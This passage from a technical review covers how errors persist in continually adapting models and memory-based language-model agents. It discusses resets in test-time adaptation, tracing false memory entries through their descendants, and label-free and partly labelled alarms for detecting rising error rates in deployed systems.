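Guha Majumdar and Saha reached a more reassuring result in August 2026. Their main experiment covered all 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C at five severities, with a fresh model for each of the 75 conditions. They compared the unadapted model with three methods: recomputing means and spreads, Tent, and their own implementation of EATA, which minimises entropy only on confident and varied examples.

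Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average (95% interval 10.3 to 16.3). It lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, all with mild image damage that the original model already handled well. Its largest reported loss was 1.1 points, on slightly brightened images. Tent made only 50 updates in each condition, so these losses show that adaptation did harm but not whether the harm would have lasted.

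For the long stream, they chose six kinds of damage at the highest severity and ran 32 batches of each, without resets. After the sixth, the first two came round again, which made 256 batches in all. Accuracy on these two was:

| Damage | Method | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Recomputed mean and spread | 72.46% | 72.46% |
| Gaussian noise | Tent | 74.37% | 76.37% |
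| Gaussian noise | EATA | 72.46% | 72.46% |
| Motion blur | Recomputed mean and spread | 85.94% | 85.94% |
| Motion blur | Tent | 86.52% | 86.67% |
| Motion blur | EATA | 86.04% | 86.04% |

No method lost accuracy, and Tent improved a little. The identical scores in the first and fourth rows suggest that both visits used the same images, so some of Tent's gain may come from having trained on them before. EATA's result is weak evidence of safety because EATA had probably learned very little, whether correct or incorrect. In the main experiment, its accuracy differed from the recomputing baseline's by only 0.09 points on average.

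By contrast, Tent averaged 20.1% over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C in tests by Sójka and colleagues. The starting model probably doesn't explain the difference, because in all three CIFAR-10-C studies the researchers took their models from the same public collection, and the unadapted model scores 56.5% on the most severe damage.

The difference in stream length alone could explain the disagreement. Twenty passes with batches of 64 take about 47,000 updates, more than 180 times as many as the 256-batch stream. If Tent scored about 79% while it worked and 10% (chance level) afterwards, an average of 20.1% would mean it worked for about three passes, or 7,000 updates. A gradual decline would also fit that average. In either case, 256 updates could easily be too few for the damage to show.

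Models can fail sooner when the stream clusters examples by class. In the clustered stream used by Hoang and colleagues, CoTTA and EATA had accuracies below 20% on the first pass. Sójka and colleagues used ordinary class order, and over 20 passes CoTTA averaged 56.0% and EATA 61.6%. RoTTA averaged 82.3% with ordinary order and 48.7% in the clustered stream. These comparisons cross two sets of experiments, so other settings may contribute. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* also notes in an appendix that CoTTA's original evaluation repeated its conditions ten times without revealing the problem, and attributes this to the evaluation's random class order. Shuffling the order of the conditions did not prevent the collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe no clustering by class, so their stream was probably the easier kind.

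The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is harder to judge. Guha Majumdar and Saha used 0.001 throughout. Sójka and colleagues found that multiplying the rate by ten cut CoTTA's accuracy over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 10.3%. The same change cut RoTTA's accuracy only from 82.3% to 80.6%, but multiplying the rate by 50 cut it to 28.9%. They didn't vary the rate for Tent. Extending the 256-batch stream to 10,000 batches at two or three learning rates, with and without clustered classes, would separate the three explanations.

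Long streams don't always end in collapse. In a 2026 study of resets by Lim, Hwang and Lee, EATA's accuracy rose from 31% to 36% over 20 visits to ImageNet-C. In the study by Hoang and colleagues, its accuracy was 1% after 20 visits. That study used 15 kinds of damage instead of four and clustered the images by class.

### What resets erase and what they cost

A reset returns some or all of the changed state to an earlier saved version. The designer chooses when to reset and how much to restore.

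| Reset | What it erases | What happens to an error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full, on a schedule | All learning since the saved version | Disappears on a fixed date |
| Full, on a trigger | The same | Lasts until something sets off the trigger |
| Chosen layers | Learning in those layers | May survive in the others |
| Blend of old and new weights | A share of every change | Shrinks by that share |
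| A few random weights per update | A little of everything | Decays gradually |

RDumb, a method from 2023, restores all the weights every 1,000 updates. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares accuracy in the ten batches before and the ten batches after each reset on the hardest version of CCC. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average. The helpful ones raised it by 4.3 points. After a drop, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier best.

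Going by these figures, the average reset lowers accuracy by about two points in the first ten batches after it. But over the whole stream, resets raised accuracy from 0.3% to 9.8%, because the underlying method, ETA (EATA without its pull towards the original weights), collapsed without them. A tester who looked only at the batches around each reset would conclude that resets do more harm than good.

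Lim and colleagues' own method resets when predictions concentrate on fewer classes than is normal for that model. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins. About 38% of these resets still lowered accuracy, but only by 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. Accuracy reached 17.1%. On the easiest version of CCC, the gain over RDumb was much smaller, from 49.5% to 51.2%.

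*Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) blends the original and current weights instead. It does this when the number of predictions that change from one update to the next rises rapidly. The original weights make up at least half of the blend, so each reset removes at least half, but not all, of an error's change to the weights. On the medium version of CCC, this method scored 43.7%, compared with 38.9% for RDumb. In another experiment, resetting a different method at four arbitrarily chosen times did not improve its long-run accuracy.

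The two studies report conflicting results for EATA without resets. On the hardest version of CCC, Wang and colleagues measured 8.7%, well above their unadapted model's 1.5%, while Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%, below their unadapted model's 1.3%. Whether a method appears to collapse can evidently depend on its implementation or settings.

Resetting a model on a regular schedule can also look more effective when test conditions change at regular intervals than it would in use. In one set of CCC runs where every condition lasted equally long, RDumb's resets raised the accuracy of a method called ROID from 9.6% to 14.0%. When Lim and colleagues varied the lengths at random, the same resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%.

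Some errors may survive a reset because another part of the system retains them. To recover useful learning after each reset, Lim and colleagues save averages of the earlier weights and pull important weights back towards them. When they delayed the resets, damaged weights entered these averages. With the longer delay, ETA's accuracy on the 20th visit to ImageNet-C was 28.1%, compared with 39.1% without the delay and 35.8% with no resets.

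Resets complicate the forked-copy test too. If the system restores all its weights every 1,000 updates, an error planted at update 10 can last 990 updates, but one planted at update 900 can last only 100. The tester should plant errors at several points between resets and repeat some runs with resets off to see how long the errors last on their own. If resets depend on a trigger, the planted error may cause a reset only in its own copy. That copy then loses useful learning that the clean copy keeps, and the difference can look like residue even though the error is gone.

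### Drops between measurements

Suppose a reset lowers accuracy by 11.6 points at the start of a condition that lasts 1,000 batches, and accuracy recovers steadily over the first 214 batches. A tester who measures only at the end of the condition will see no loss. Averaging over all 1,000 batches shows a loss of 1.2 points, but a user who arrives in the first few batches experiences a loss nearly ten times as large.

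Lim and colleagues plotted the accuracy of RDumb and their own method over about 110,000 batches, then over a stretch of 2,000. In the shorter plot, RDumb's accuracy swung much more widely than their method's. Ordinary continual training can produce similar dips without any reset. When training on a new task begins, accuracy on old tasks may fall sharply and then largely recover, an effect known as the stability gap.

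It therefore makes sense to measure after every batch just after a change of condition or a reset, and less often once accuracy has settled. The regular measurement interval shouldn't match the reset interval, because a tester who measures every 1,000 batches while the system resets every 1,000 will always measure it at the same stage of recovery.

Frequent accuracy measurements don't show how long individual errors last, and neither do the theoretical bounds on self-training. Sójka and colleagues come closer with the negative flip rate, the share of images that the original model classified correctly and the adapted one gets wrong. For CoTTA on ImageNet-C, this share rose with every repetition, even while accuracy was still high. But the rate doesn't identify which images stay wrong. A tester can find out by saving every prediction and counting, for example, how many of the images that first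 flipped on visit 3 are still wrong on visits 4, 8 and 20.

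## Tracing errors through an agent's written memory

A written memory consists of separate entries, so a tester can trace a false entry from the task that produced it to the tasks where the agent used it, and then to any new entries that resulted.

An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, for example by searching a website or running code. For each task, an agent with a written memory usually retrieves entries that resemble it, acts with those entries in its context, and records what it did and how the task ended. Later it summarises some of these records as general rules, such as "check the client's country before choosing a tax rate", and stores those rules in its memory.

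### Reuse and reproduction

The invoice assistant's false note, "bills in dollars", can do harm in two ways. In direct reuse, the assistant retrieves the note and drafts another dollar invoice. In error reproduction, a term introduced by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, it writes the note again from its own invoices, as in the monthly refresh described earlier. (This is a different group from Wang, Tong and colleagues, who studied resets.)

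Deleting the original note only stops the assistant from reusing it directly. The invoices remain, along with any notes already derived from them, which Wang and colleagues call descendants. The invoices can also mislead the assistant without being summarised, if it retrieves one as a template for the next.

### The tracing procedure

The tester first gives every entry a permanent identifier and stores its source (a user, an imported document or the agent), when it was supplied, and which records it came from. If the agent merges or rewrites entries, the result gets a new identifier. For every task, the system then logs which entries were in the agent's context.

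These logs are enough to work out ancestry. Suppose the agent writes a rule $s$ from a set of records $H$, and $P(m)$ is the set of stored rules that were in its context when it produced record $m$. The parents of $s$ are then

$$P(s) = \bigcup_{m \in H} P(m)$$

and repeating the calculation gives the grandparents and so on.

Finally, the tester makes copies of the memory, deletes a different part of the family from each, and reruns the same tasks. The table shows invented results for the invoice assistant, whose clean copy drafts 2 of every 100 invoices in dollars.

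| Deleted | Dollar drafts per 100, straight away | After the next monthly refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 |
| The original note | 60 | 88 |
| The note and its descendants | 15 | 85 |
| The same notes and the dollar invoices | 2 | 2 |

In this example, deleting all the false notes nearly fixes the drafts, but the refresh then recreates the error from the invoices. A test run only on the day of the deletion would miss this. The firm can't delete invoices it has already sent, but it can exclude them from the refresh.

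A smaller memory also changes what the agent retrieves, so the tester should delete the same number of unrelated entries of similar age from one more copy. Otherwise, the tester might think that deleting the error caused an effect that any deletion would have caused.

If the agent writes a rule from five records, and had five stored rules in its context for each record, the new rule can descend from 25 earlier ones. After a few rounds, much of the memory may descend from any given early entry. Deleting all the descendants would also remove a lot of sound learning, so the tester needs to read them to find which ones repeat the error.

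An entry in the agent's context may also have had no influence on the task. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that replacing agents' condensed experience with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower their success. A retrieval log therefore shows only which entries could have affected a task, and the tester has to rerun the task without an entry to find out whether it did.

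### Comparing a memory with a corrected one

A tester can also correct all the errors at once instead of removing one. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this for AgentDriver, which plans a car's path over the next three seconds. For each new situation, AgentDriver retrieves the most similar earlier one and uses the path it planned then as an example. In the corrected version, each example showed the true path instead of the one the agent had planned.

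The agent started with 180 correct examples and worked through 2,000 test cases. The researchers compared three rules for adding its own work to memory. The first added everything, the second added what a language model approved, and the third added only paths close enough to the true one, to simulate a careful human checker. Under all three, the agent immediately did worse than its corrected version. The gap then widened under the first two rules but closed under the third, where the agent overtook the corrected version after roughly 2,000 tasks, which was slightly surprising.

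Reproduction may explain part of the widening, but probably not all of it. Xiong and colleagues also found that the more closely a stored task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output follows the stored output. A larger memory contains closer matches, so as both versions grow, the agent copies more faithfully from each. This increases both the benefit of good examples in the corrected version and the harm from bad ones in the other, even if the share of faulty records stays the same.

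In another experiment, they isolated direct reuse by adding random noise to the paths in the initial memory and keeping the agent from storing anything new. Performance still dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though errors could not spread into new memories.

The corrected-memory comparison covered only AgentDriver, but the study also tested the rules for adding records on two other agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, and the other identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The table gives success rates in per cent.

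| Records added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Checked against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. The researchers also tried deleting a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and had done badly on those tasks. This helped only if the judge was good. With the strict check, deletion raised the success rates of all three agents, including from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With the language model as judge, it lowered that rate from 60.7% to 53.1%.

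### Memories that help at first

An early test can make a harmful memory look useful. Song and colleagues ran an agent that stored lessons from all its attempts, successful or not, without merging or revising them. Its performance rose at first but eventually fell below that of an agent with no memory.

Even checking each answer wouldn't keep out every bad lesson, because an agent can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and then store that reasoning. Their own method, Hippo, therefore makes several attempts at each task and looks for lessons whenever an attempt fails, or succeeds for the wrong reasons. It compares each new lesson with related entries, merges duplicates and states when each piece of conflicting advice applies.

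On WebArena, a set of 764 tasks on realistic websites, Hippo raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% without memory to 72.9%. Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that stores recurring routines, scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below the agent without memory on all four models tested.

The rise and fall doesn't prove that errors were reproducing, because a large memory store also contains duplicates, contradictions and advice that doesn't fit the task. Running the same stream with a corrected memory, as Xiong and colleagues did, would help distinguish these causes. If the decline still occurs with the corrected memory, factual errors can't be the only cause.

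### Ten rounds with four kinds of memory

In a study from October 2026, Wang and colleagues compare four designs to examine whether agents should store rules. One stores records of past attempts, one stores rules derived from them, and one stores both. The fourth, which they call Anti-Persistence, stores only records and a log of outcomes. Before each task, it either shows the agent some similar records or uses them to write guidance that it discards after the task, depending on what worked for similar tasks before.

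The researchers tested these designs with three open models on household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives selected success rates (%) after the tenth round, averaged over three seeds.

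| Model and tasks | Records | Rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
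| Average of all nine combinations | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. On science tasks with Gemma, storing both records and rules scored 2.2 points higher. On household tasks with Gemma, Reflexion, an older method that writes reflections on past attempts, scored 98.0%, against 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. Both differences amount to about one test task, so these results are close to ties.

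Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. With Llama on science tasks, the agent that stored both records and rules declined in the later rounds and ended at 7.2%, below the 9.4% of an agent with no memory. AutoRefine, which scores its rules and regularly deletes the worst, beat the plain rule memory in two of the nine combinations, tied in one and did worse in six. But it also retrieves and writes rules differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of deleting bad rules.

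Anti-Persistence also differs from the other designs in several ways. A narrower experiment kept the on-the-spot guidance and changed only whether the agent discarded it or stored it for later. Discarding was better in all four combinations tested. On household tasks, the gap was 28 points for Llama (54.7% against 26.7%) but only 3.3 points for Qwen.

This is good evidence that storing guidance did harm in these settings, but it doesn't show how. Discarding the guidance prevents the agent from reusing it directly, and also prevents stored rules from reproducing errors. To separate these two effects, a third version could store and reuse the guidance but exclude any record made with its help when writing new rules. If that version did as badly as the one that stored everything, direct reuse would be the main cause.

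### What the ancestry records show

Wang and colleagues also looked for reproduction directly. They flagged a stored rule if it had been in use in at least three test tasks and the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower when it retrieved the rule than when it didn't. They then compared rules that had a flagged parent with rules that had none.

In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on household tasks. The researchers say this is consistent with error reproduction but does not prove it. They don't report how many rules were in each group, and they had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

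The flags are weak evidence that a rule is wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its tasks, whether or not it retrieves a harmless rule. If it retrieves the rule in three test tasks, the rule gets a flag if the agent succeeds in at most one of them, which happens half the time.

Random flags wouldn't create a gap by themselves, but parents and descendants often concern the same kind of task. If those tasks are hard, both rules may get flags even though the descendant inherited no mistake. The agent may also retrieve both rules in the same three tasks, and then the same bad luck counts against both. A stronger test would be to plant a known false rule in one of two forked copies, then read the new rules in each copy and count how many repeat the false rule.

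Two smaller experiments changed the stored rules directly. In the first, Qwen attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It succeeded in 23% without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Qwen completed about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with none. The researchers kept the skills fixed, so the result applies only to direct reuse.

The second experiment used GPT-5.5 to check new skills before storing them. On shopping tasks, this raised the rule memory's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, Anti-Persistence's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Skills that passed a check can evidently still do harm when an agent keeps them in its memory. The researchers gave no measures of uncertainty for either experiment, so small differences mean little.

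### Four groups of cases for each new lesson

A lesson can improve the task that produced it and still be wrong elsewhere. In November 2026, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested self-written lessons by comparing an agent's scores with and without each one on four groups of cases. Suppose a client writes, "Please bill us in dollars from now on," and the invoice assistant learns "use the currency in the client's latest email". The groups might be:

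| Group | Example | Effect of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Draft that client's next invoice | Correct |
| Near transfer | Another client asks to switch to Swiss francs | Correct |
| Superficially similar | A client forwards a supplier's quotation in dollars | Wrong currency |
| Earlier successes | Redraft euro invoices that were right last month | Some may become wrong |

Tang and colleagues found that many lessons helped with near transfer but did harm in superficially similar cases. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors accumulated as the agent stored lessons one after another, especially if it kept every lesson that improved performance on the task the lesson came from. Some harmful lessons became safe after the researchers narrowed them. In the example, "use the currency the client asks us to bill in" would handle all four cases.

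They then built these tests into a system that stores a lesson only if it helps in new cases, holds up in cases chosen to make it fail, and preserves earlier successes. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that gave enough improvement but did badly on the other tests. Those 101 failed in 22.8% of the cases chosen to make them fail, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons.

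Much of that difference arises because the system selects lessons by the same measure. The share of stored lessons that damaged performance on separate tasks is a fairer measure. It was 3.6% with the full set of tests and 10.6% when the tests left out the cases chosen to make lessons fail.

Some bad lessons will still pass. The default test uses 16 such cases, so a lesson that does harm in 10% of similar situations would pass all 16 about 19% of the time. The method also needs a reliable automatic check of each result. Using a language model as the judge instead lowered success on WebArena from 39.8% to 36.7%.

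These tests measure a lesson's effect when the agent first stores it. To measure persistence, a tester can rerun all four groups of cases after later updates. The superficially similar cases matter most here, because a client who gets correct invoices has no reason to complain about a lesson that will lead the agent to bill another client incorrectly.

### Summaries that the agent keeps rewriting

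Some agents keep one running summary instead of separate entries, and rewrite it after every step using the old summary, the last action and the new observation. A false claim then passes from one version to the next without any retrieval. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls the persistence of such claims self-consistency bias.

They argue that researchers should measure the persistence of errors together with the retention of correct facts, since a summary that drops everything contains no errors. Suppose one agent has a 99% chance of keeping each correct claim in a rewrite and a 95% chance of keeping each false one. After 50 rewrites, 61% of the correct claims and 8% of the false ones remain. A second agent, with a 90% chance of keeping any claim, would look better if judged by errors alone because only 0.5% of its false claims remain, but it also keeps only 0.5% of its correct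 ones.

The tester splits each summary into claims, marks which are true, and follows them through later versions. Choi and colleagues distinguish among false claims that persist, those that return after a correction, and those that the agent drops without correcting. Dropping a false claim can look like a repair, but the agent's memory may still lack the correct information. For example, an assistant that drops the false claim that it has already sent an invoice still has to check whether it sent one.

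Their own claim-by-claim analysis covers only one run of a baseline agent, in which errors persisted even though the agent observed evidence against them. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. The main experiment compares four additional training objectives by how well the agent then performs its tasks. Training the model to predict a reward-related label worked best, even better than combining all four objectives. These comparisons don't show whether the best-performing model kept fewer false claims or more true ones, because they measure task success.

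### How many copies an error makes

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent uses each faulty entry in four tasks, and each use has a 20% chance of leading to another faulty entry. On average, an entry then produces $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ new ones. Those produce 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

If the chance is 30%, each entry produces 1.2 new ones on average, and the expected total grows without limit, reaching about 26 entries in the first ten generations. The expected total stays finite only if the average is below one, so deleting entries sooner can stop the growth. If the agent uses each entry only twice before somebody removes it, the average at 30% falls to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5.

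Averages can mislead a tester who follows only a few errors. Even at 30%, if the uses are independent, about 60% of the original errors eventually die out, and the other 40% account for all the growth. A tester who planted three errors would see all three die out about a fifth of the time.

Errors in a real memory can't grow without limit either. If the assistant drafts four invoices a month for a client, a second copy of the false note doesn't create four more invoices, because both copies apply to the same four. The number of wrong invoices levels off, but the error becomes harder to delete as copies accumulate.

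The 20% itself combines several steps. Perhaps the agent later summarises half of the records made with the faulty entry, half of those summaries repeat the error, and the system stores 80% of the resulting entries, which gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. To estimate these shares, a log must hold:

- for every entry, its identifier, its origin, when it was stored and deleted, and whether it states the error;
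- for every task, the entries in the agent's context and the record that resulted;
- for every summarising step, the records the agent read and the entries it proposed, including those the system rejected.

A tester who doesn't have the rejected entries can't tell whether an agent rarely repeats an error or a filter catches the repeats. Wang and colleagues' audit had this problem because it covered only stored rules. Their analysis separates the same stages, but for a single summarising step: the probabilities that a flagged rule was in the history of the records, that the result is then flagged, and that the system stores it. They warn against treating the second probability as a growth factor, since it doesn't count how many copies each faulty rule produces.

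If a new entry has two faulty parents, the tester should give each parent half the credit, or the new entry will be counted twice in the total. Including recent entries before they have had time to produce copies makes the average too low.

Finally, the assistant may repeat the mistake independently of the old note, for example by rereading the supplier's dollar quotation. Suppose a new false note follows 20% of uses, but also follows 15% of the same tasks in a clean fork. Reproduction then accounts for only 5 percentage points, and the expected total per original falls from 5 to 1.25. In that case, removing or labelling the quotation would prevent more false notes than tracing descendants would.

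## Monitoring a live model whose labels are missing or shaped by its own outputs

Tests that use planted errors, labelled image streams or memory logs all require a tester who knows the right answers, called labels. A live system often has no labels. Nobody marks each of the invoice assistant's drafts as right or wrong, so the operator can't simply count mistakes. When labels do arrive, the system's own outputs may have influenced them. If the assistant drafts an invoice in dollars and a bookkeeper approves it without checking, the approval enters the training data as evidence that dollars were correct.

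### An alarm that works without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for classifiers that keep adapting to unlabelled inputs. It tracks the running test risk, which is the average error rate since deployment. If $R_k$ is the expected error rate on batch $k$ of the model version then in use, the running test risk after $t$ batches is

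$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k$$

The operator wants an alarm if this average exceeds the model's original error rate, $R_0$, by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

The operator can only estimate these rates, and checking the estimates repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If each of twenty independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each moment, wide enough that all of them hold at once with a chosen probability, so the operator can check after every batch.

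Let $U$ be an upper bound on $R_0$, calculated once from saved labelled examples, and let $L_t$ be the confidence sequence's lower bound on the running test risk. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

Schirmer and colleagues usually set the tolerance at 5 percentage points and allowed at most a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Calculating $L_t$ normally requires labels, so they use a loss proxy, a quantity computable without labels that stands in for the error rate. Theirs is the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its favourite class. The monitor flags every output whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The true error rate is then

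$$\text{share flagged} - \text{share flagged but right} + \text{share unflagged but wrong}$$

In live use, the operator can see what share of outputs the monitor flags, but not which outputs are wrong. Schirmer and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate by subtracting the share of outputs that were flagged but right. They take that share from saved labelled examples because it can't be measured live. The result is a minimum because it leaves out unflagged mistakes. If the monitor flags 25% of live outputs, and 4% of the saved examples were flagged but right, the estimated live error rate is at least 21%.

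This minimum is valid only if the share of outputs that are flagged but right has grown since the saved examples by no more than the share of live outputs that are unflagged mistakes. Suppose the live stream contains many unusual inputs that the model handles correctly but with low confidence, so that 15% of outputs are flagged but right and 3% are unflagged mistakes. The true error rate is then $25 - 15 + 3 = 13\%$, which is below the supposed minimum of 21%. The limit on false alarms depends on this assumption, which the operator can't check without the missing labels.

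The threshold also has to change with the model. Tent, for example, trains a model to be more certain, so a threshold set on the first day would flag fewer and fewer outputs even if the model kept making the same mistakes. So after every update, the monitor runs the new version on 1,000 saved labelled examples and picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which here balances missed mistakes against false flags.

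### How well the alarm worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on photos with and without severe noise, portraits from several decades of American school yearbooks, and satellite images from later years than the training data. For every method, the alarm went off after fewer than 25 batches of severely noisy photos. It also detected the higher error rate on the yearbook portraits. It stayed off for the clean photos and the satellite images, where the true error rate remained within the limit. When noise increased gradually, the alarm went off only slightly later than one that used labels.

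A simpler monitor that treated average uncertainty as the error rate missed the problem on the yearbook portraits for every method. It also raised a false alarm for CoTTA on clean photos.

The researchers then made Tent collapse by raising its learning rate to 0.1. They set the tolerance at 20 points so that noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The model soon put every image in the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. This probably worked because a model that always gives one answer is wrong on nearly all the saved examples, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

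The researchers had labels for these streams, so they could check the assumption. It held most of the time in nearly all their tests, with small violations early in some streams. It failed throughout for a model that never adapted and faced severe noise. For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, the bound was so far below the true error rate that the alarm missed severe shifts. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class's typical features gave a tighter bound.

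Even when the assumption holds, the alarm can miss a persistent error. Once the invoice assistant has wrongly learned that the German client pays in dollars, it may predict "dollars" with as much confidence as it once predicted "euros". Its faulty drafts then go unflagged, and the calculation leaves out unflagged mistakes. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will find every problem. Recalibrating the threshold wouldn't help unless the saved examples included that client's currency.

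### Adding a small number of true labels

Checking a few outputs by hand removes the need for the assumption. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine hand-checked labels with labels from another model. They criticise purely label-free monitors for relying on assumptions that are hard to verify and for usually needing many samples to detect anything.

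Suppose a second language model judges 10,000 invoice drafts and marks 9% of them as wrong. A person checks 200 other drafts chosen at random and finds that 14% are wrong, while the judge marks only 8% of those 200. The judge has missed 6 percentage points' worth of mistakes, so the corrected estimate is

$$9\% + (14\% - 8\%) = 15\%$$

This estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad. If the judge read the same false note as the assistant, it would approve the dollar invoices in both groups, and the hand-checked sample would correct for that error. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, so the alarm comes later.

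Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, on a language model judged by another language model, and on a telecommunications task. They report faster and more accurate detection than with labels alone or no labels. They consider a fixed model, but Schirmer and colleagues had already extended the label-based alarm to a model that changes.

The hand-checked outputs must be a random sample, not the ones customers complained about, because customers report only the mistakes they notice. If the German client never reads its invoices, it will report no currency mistakes, however many the assistant makes.

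### Why a good history delays the alarm

An average since deployment reacts slowly when a model has worked well for a long time. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 9,000 batches, and then a bad update raises it to 30%. After $n$ more batches, the running average reaches the alarm level of 15% when

$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 0.10 + 0.30\,n}{9{,}000 + n} = 0.15$$

which gives $n = 3{,}000$. If the same jump had come after 90 batches, it would have taken only 30. The actual alarm would come later still, because the lower bound $L_t$ is below the average and $U$ is above the original error rate.

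An error that ends sooner may never set off the alarm. If the operator happened to fix the model after 2,000 bad batches, the running average would peak at 13.6%, even though the error rate had been 20 percentage points above usual throughout those batches. Schirmer and colleagues' alarm detected severe noise in fewer than 25 batches, but that noise was present from the first batch, so there were no earlier good batches to lower the average.

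Averaging over a recent window is faster but less reliable. The table assumes that a person checks one output per batch.

| Average over | Batches until it reaches 15% after the jump | Chance of exceeding 15% without a jump |
|---|---|---|
| All batches | 3,000 | Practically zero |
| The last 500 | 125 | About 0.02% per window |
| The last 100 | 25 | About 4% per window |

An operator using the 100-batch window would get a false alarm about once in every 25 separate windows. The operator also has to compare each window with a fixed level. If they compare it with the previous window instead, a lasting error looks like a change only once and then becomes part of the baseline.

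The cumulative-sum test, one of the classical methods listed in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), doesn't require a window length. In a simple version, the operator keeps a running total, adds 1 for each wrong output, subtracts 0.2 for every output, right or wrong, and never lets the total fall below zero. At a 10% error rate, the total tends to return to zero. At 30%, it grows by 0.1 per output on average, so it reaches 10 after about 100 outputs, however long the model worked well before. The paper's controller also chooses how to respond. It can request more labels, adapt the model, retrain it, restore an earlier version or hand the case to a person.

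None of these averages would reveal a mistake about one client. If the German client's invoices are 2 in every 1,000 outputs, and the share drafted in dollars rises from 2% to 90%, the overall error rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. Detecting that rise against a 10% background error rate would take more than 200,000 checked outputs. Checking 20 of that client's invoices would be more than enough to detect the mistake, but the operator would have to check each client separately. With 500 clients and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, every round of checks would produce about 25 false alarms.

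Operators can also put fixed probe questions to a temporary copy of the system after each update. A question about the German client's currency would reveal the mistake at the first test after the error entered the system, but only if the question was already on the list. Operators can extend the list by adding a question whenever the system stores a new claim and taking the correct answer from a contract or another independent record. Random checks of live outputs are still needed to find errors that nobody thought to ask about.

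### When the monitor and the model use the same feedback

An adapting system already calculates its prediction errors, so using them for monitoring too would be convenient. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using forecasting models that correct themselves as outcomes arrive and data that included weather, electricity and traffic series.

Their monitor works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that recent errors are unusually large compared with earlier ones. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. But the monitor went off at least once in each of the 135 runs on data with no added faults.

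Real series can contain real changes, so those alarms might not all be false. But overlap between forecasts can cause false alarms. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes and have similar errors. In artificial data without any change, a standard version of the monitor raised 2 or 3 false alarms in 60 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, and 58 or 59 when forecasts shared them. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee as long as the model producing the errors did not itself learn. Operators of text systems face a similar issue, because ten faulty invoices based on one false note are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

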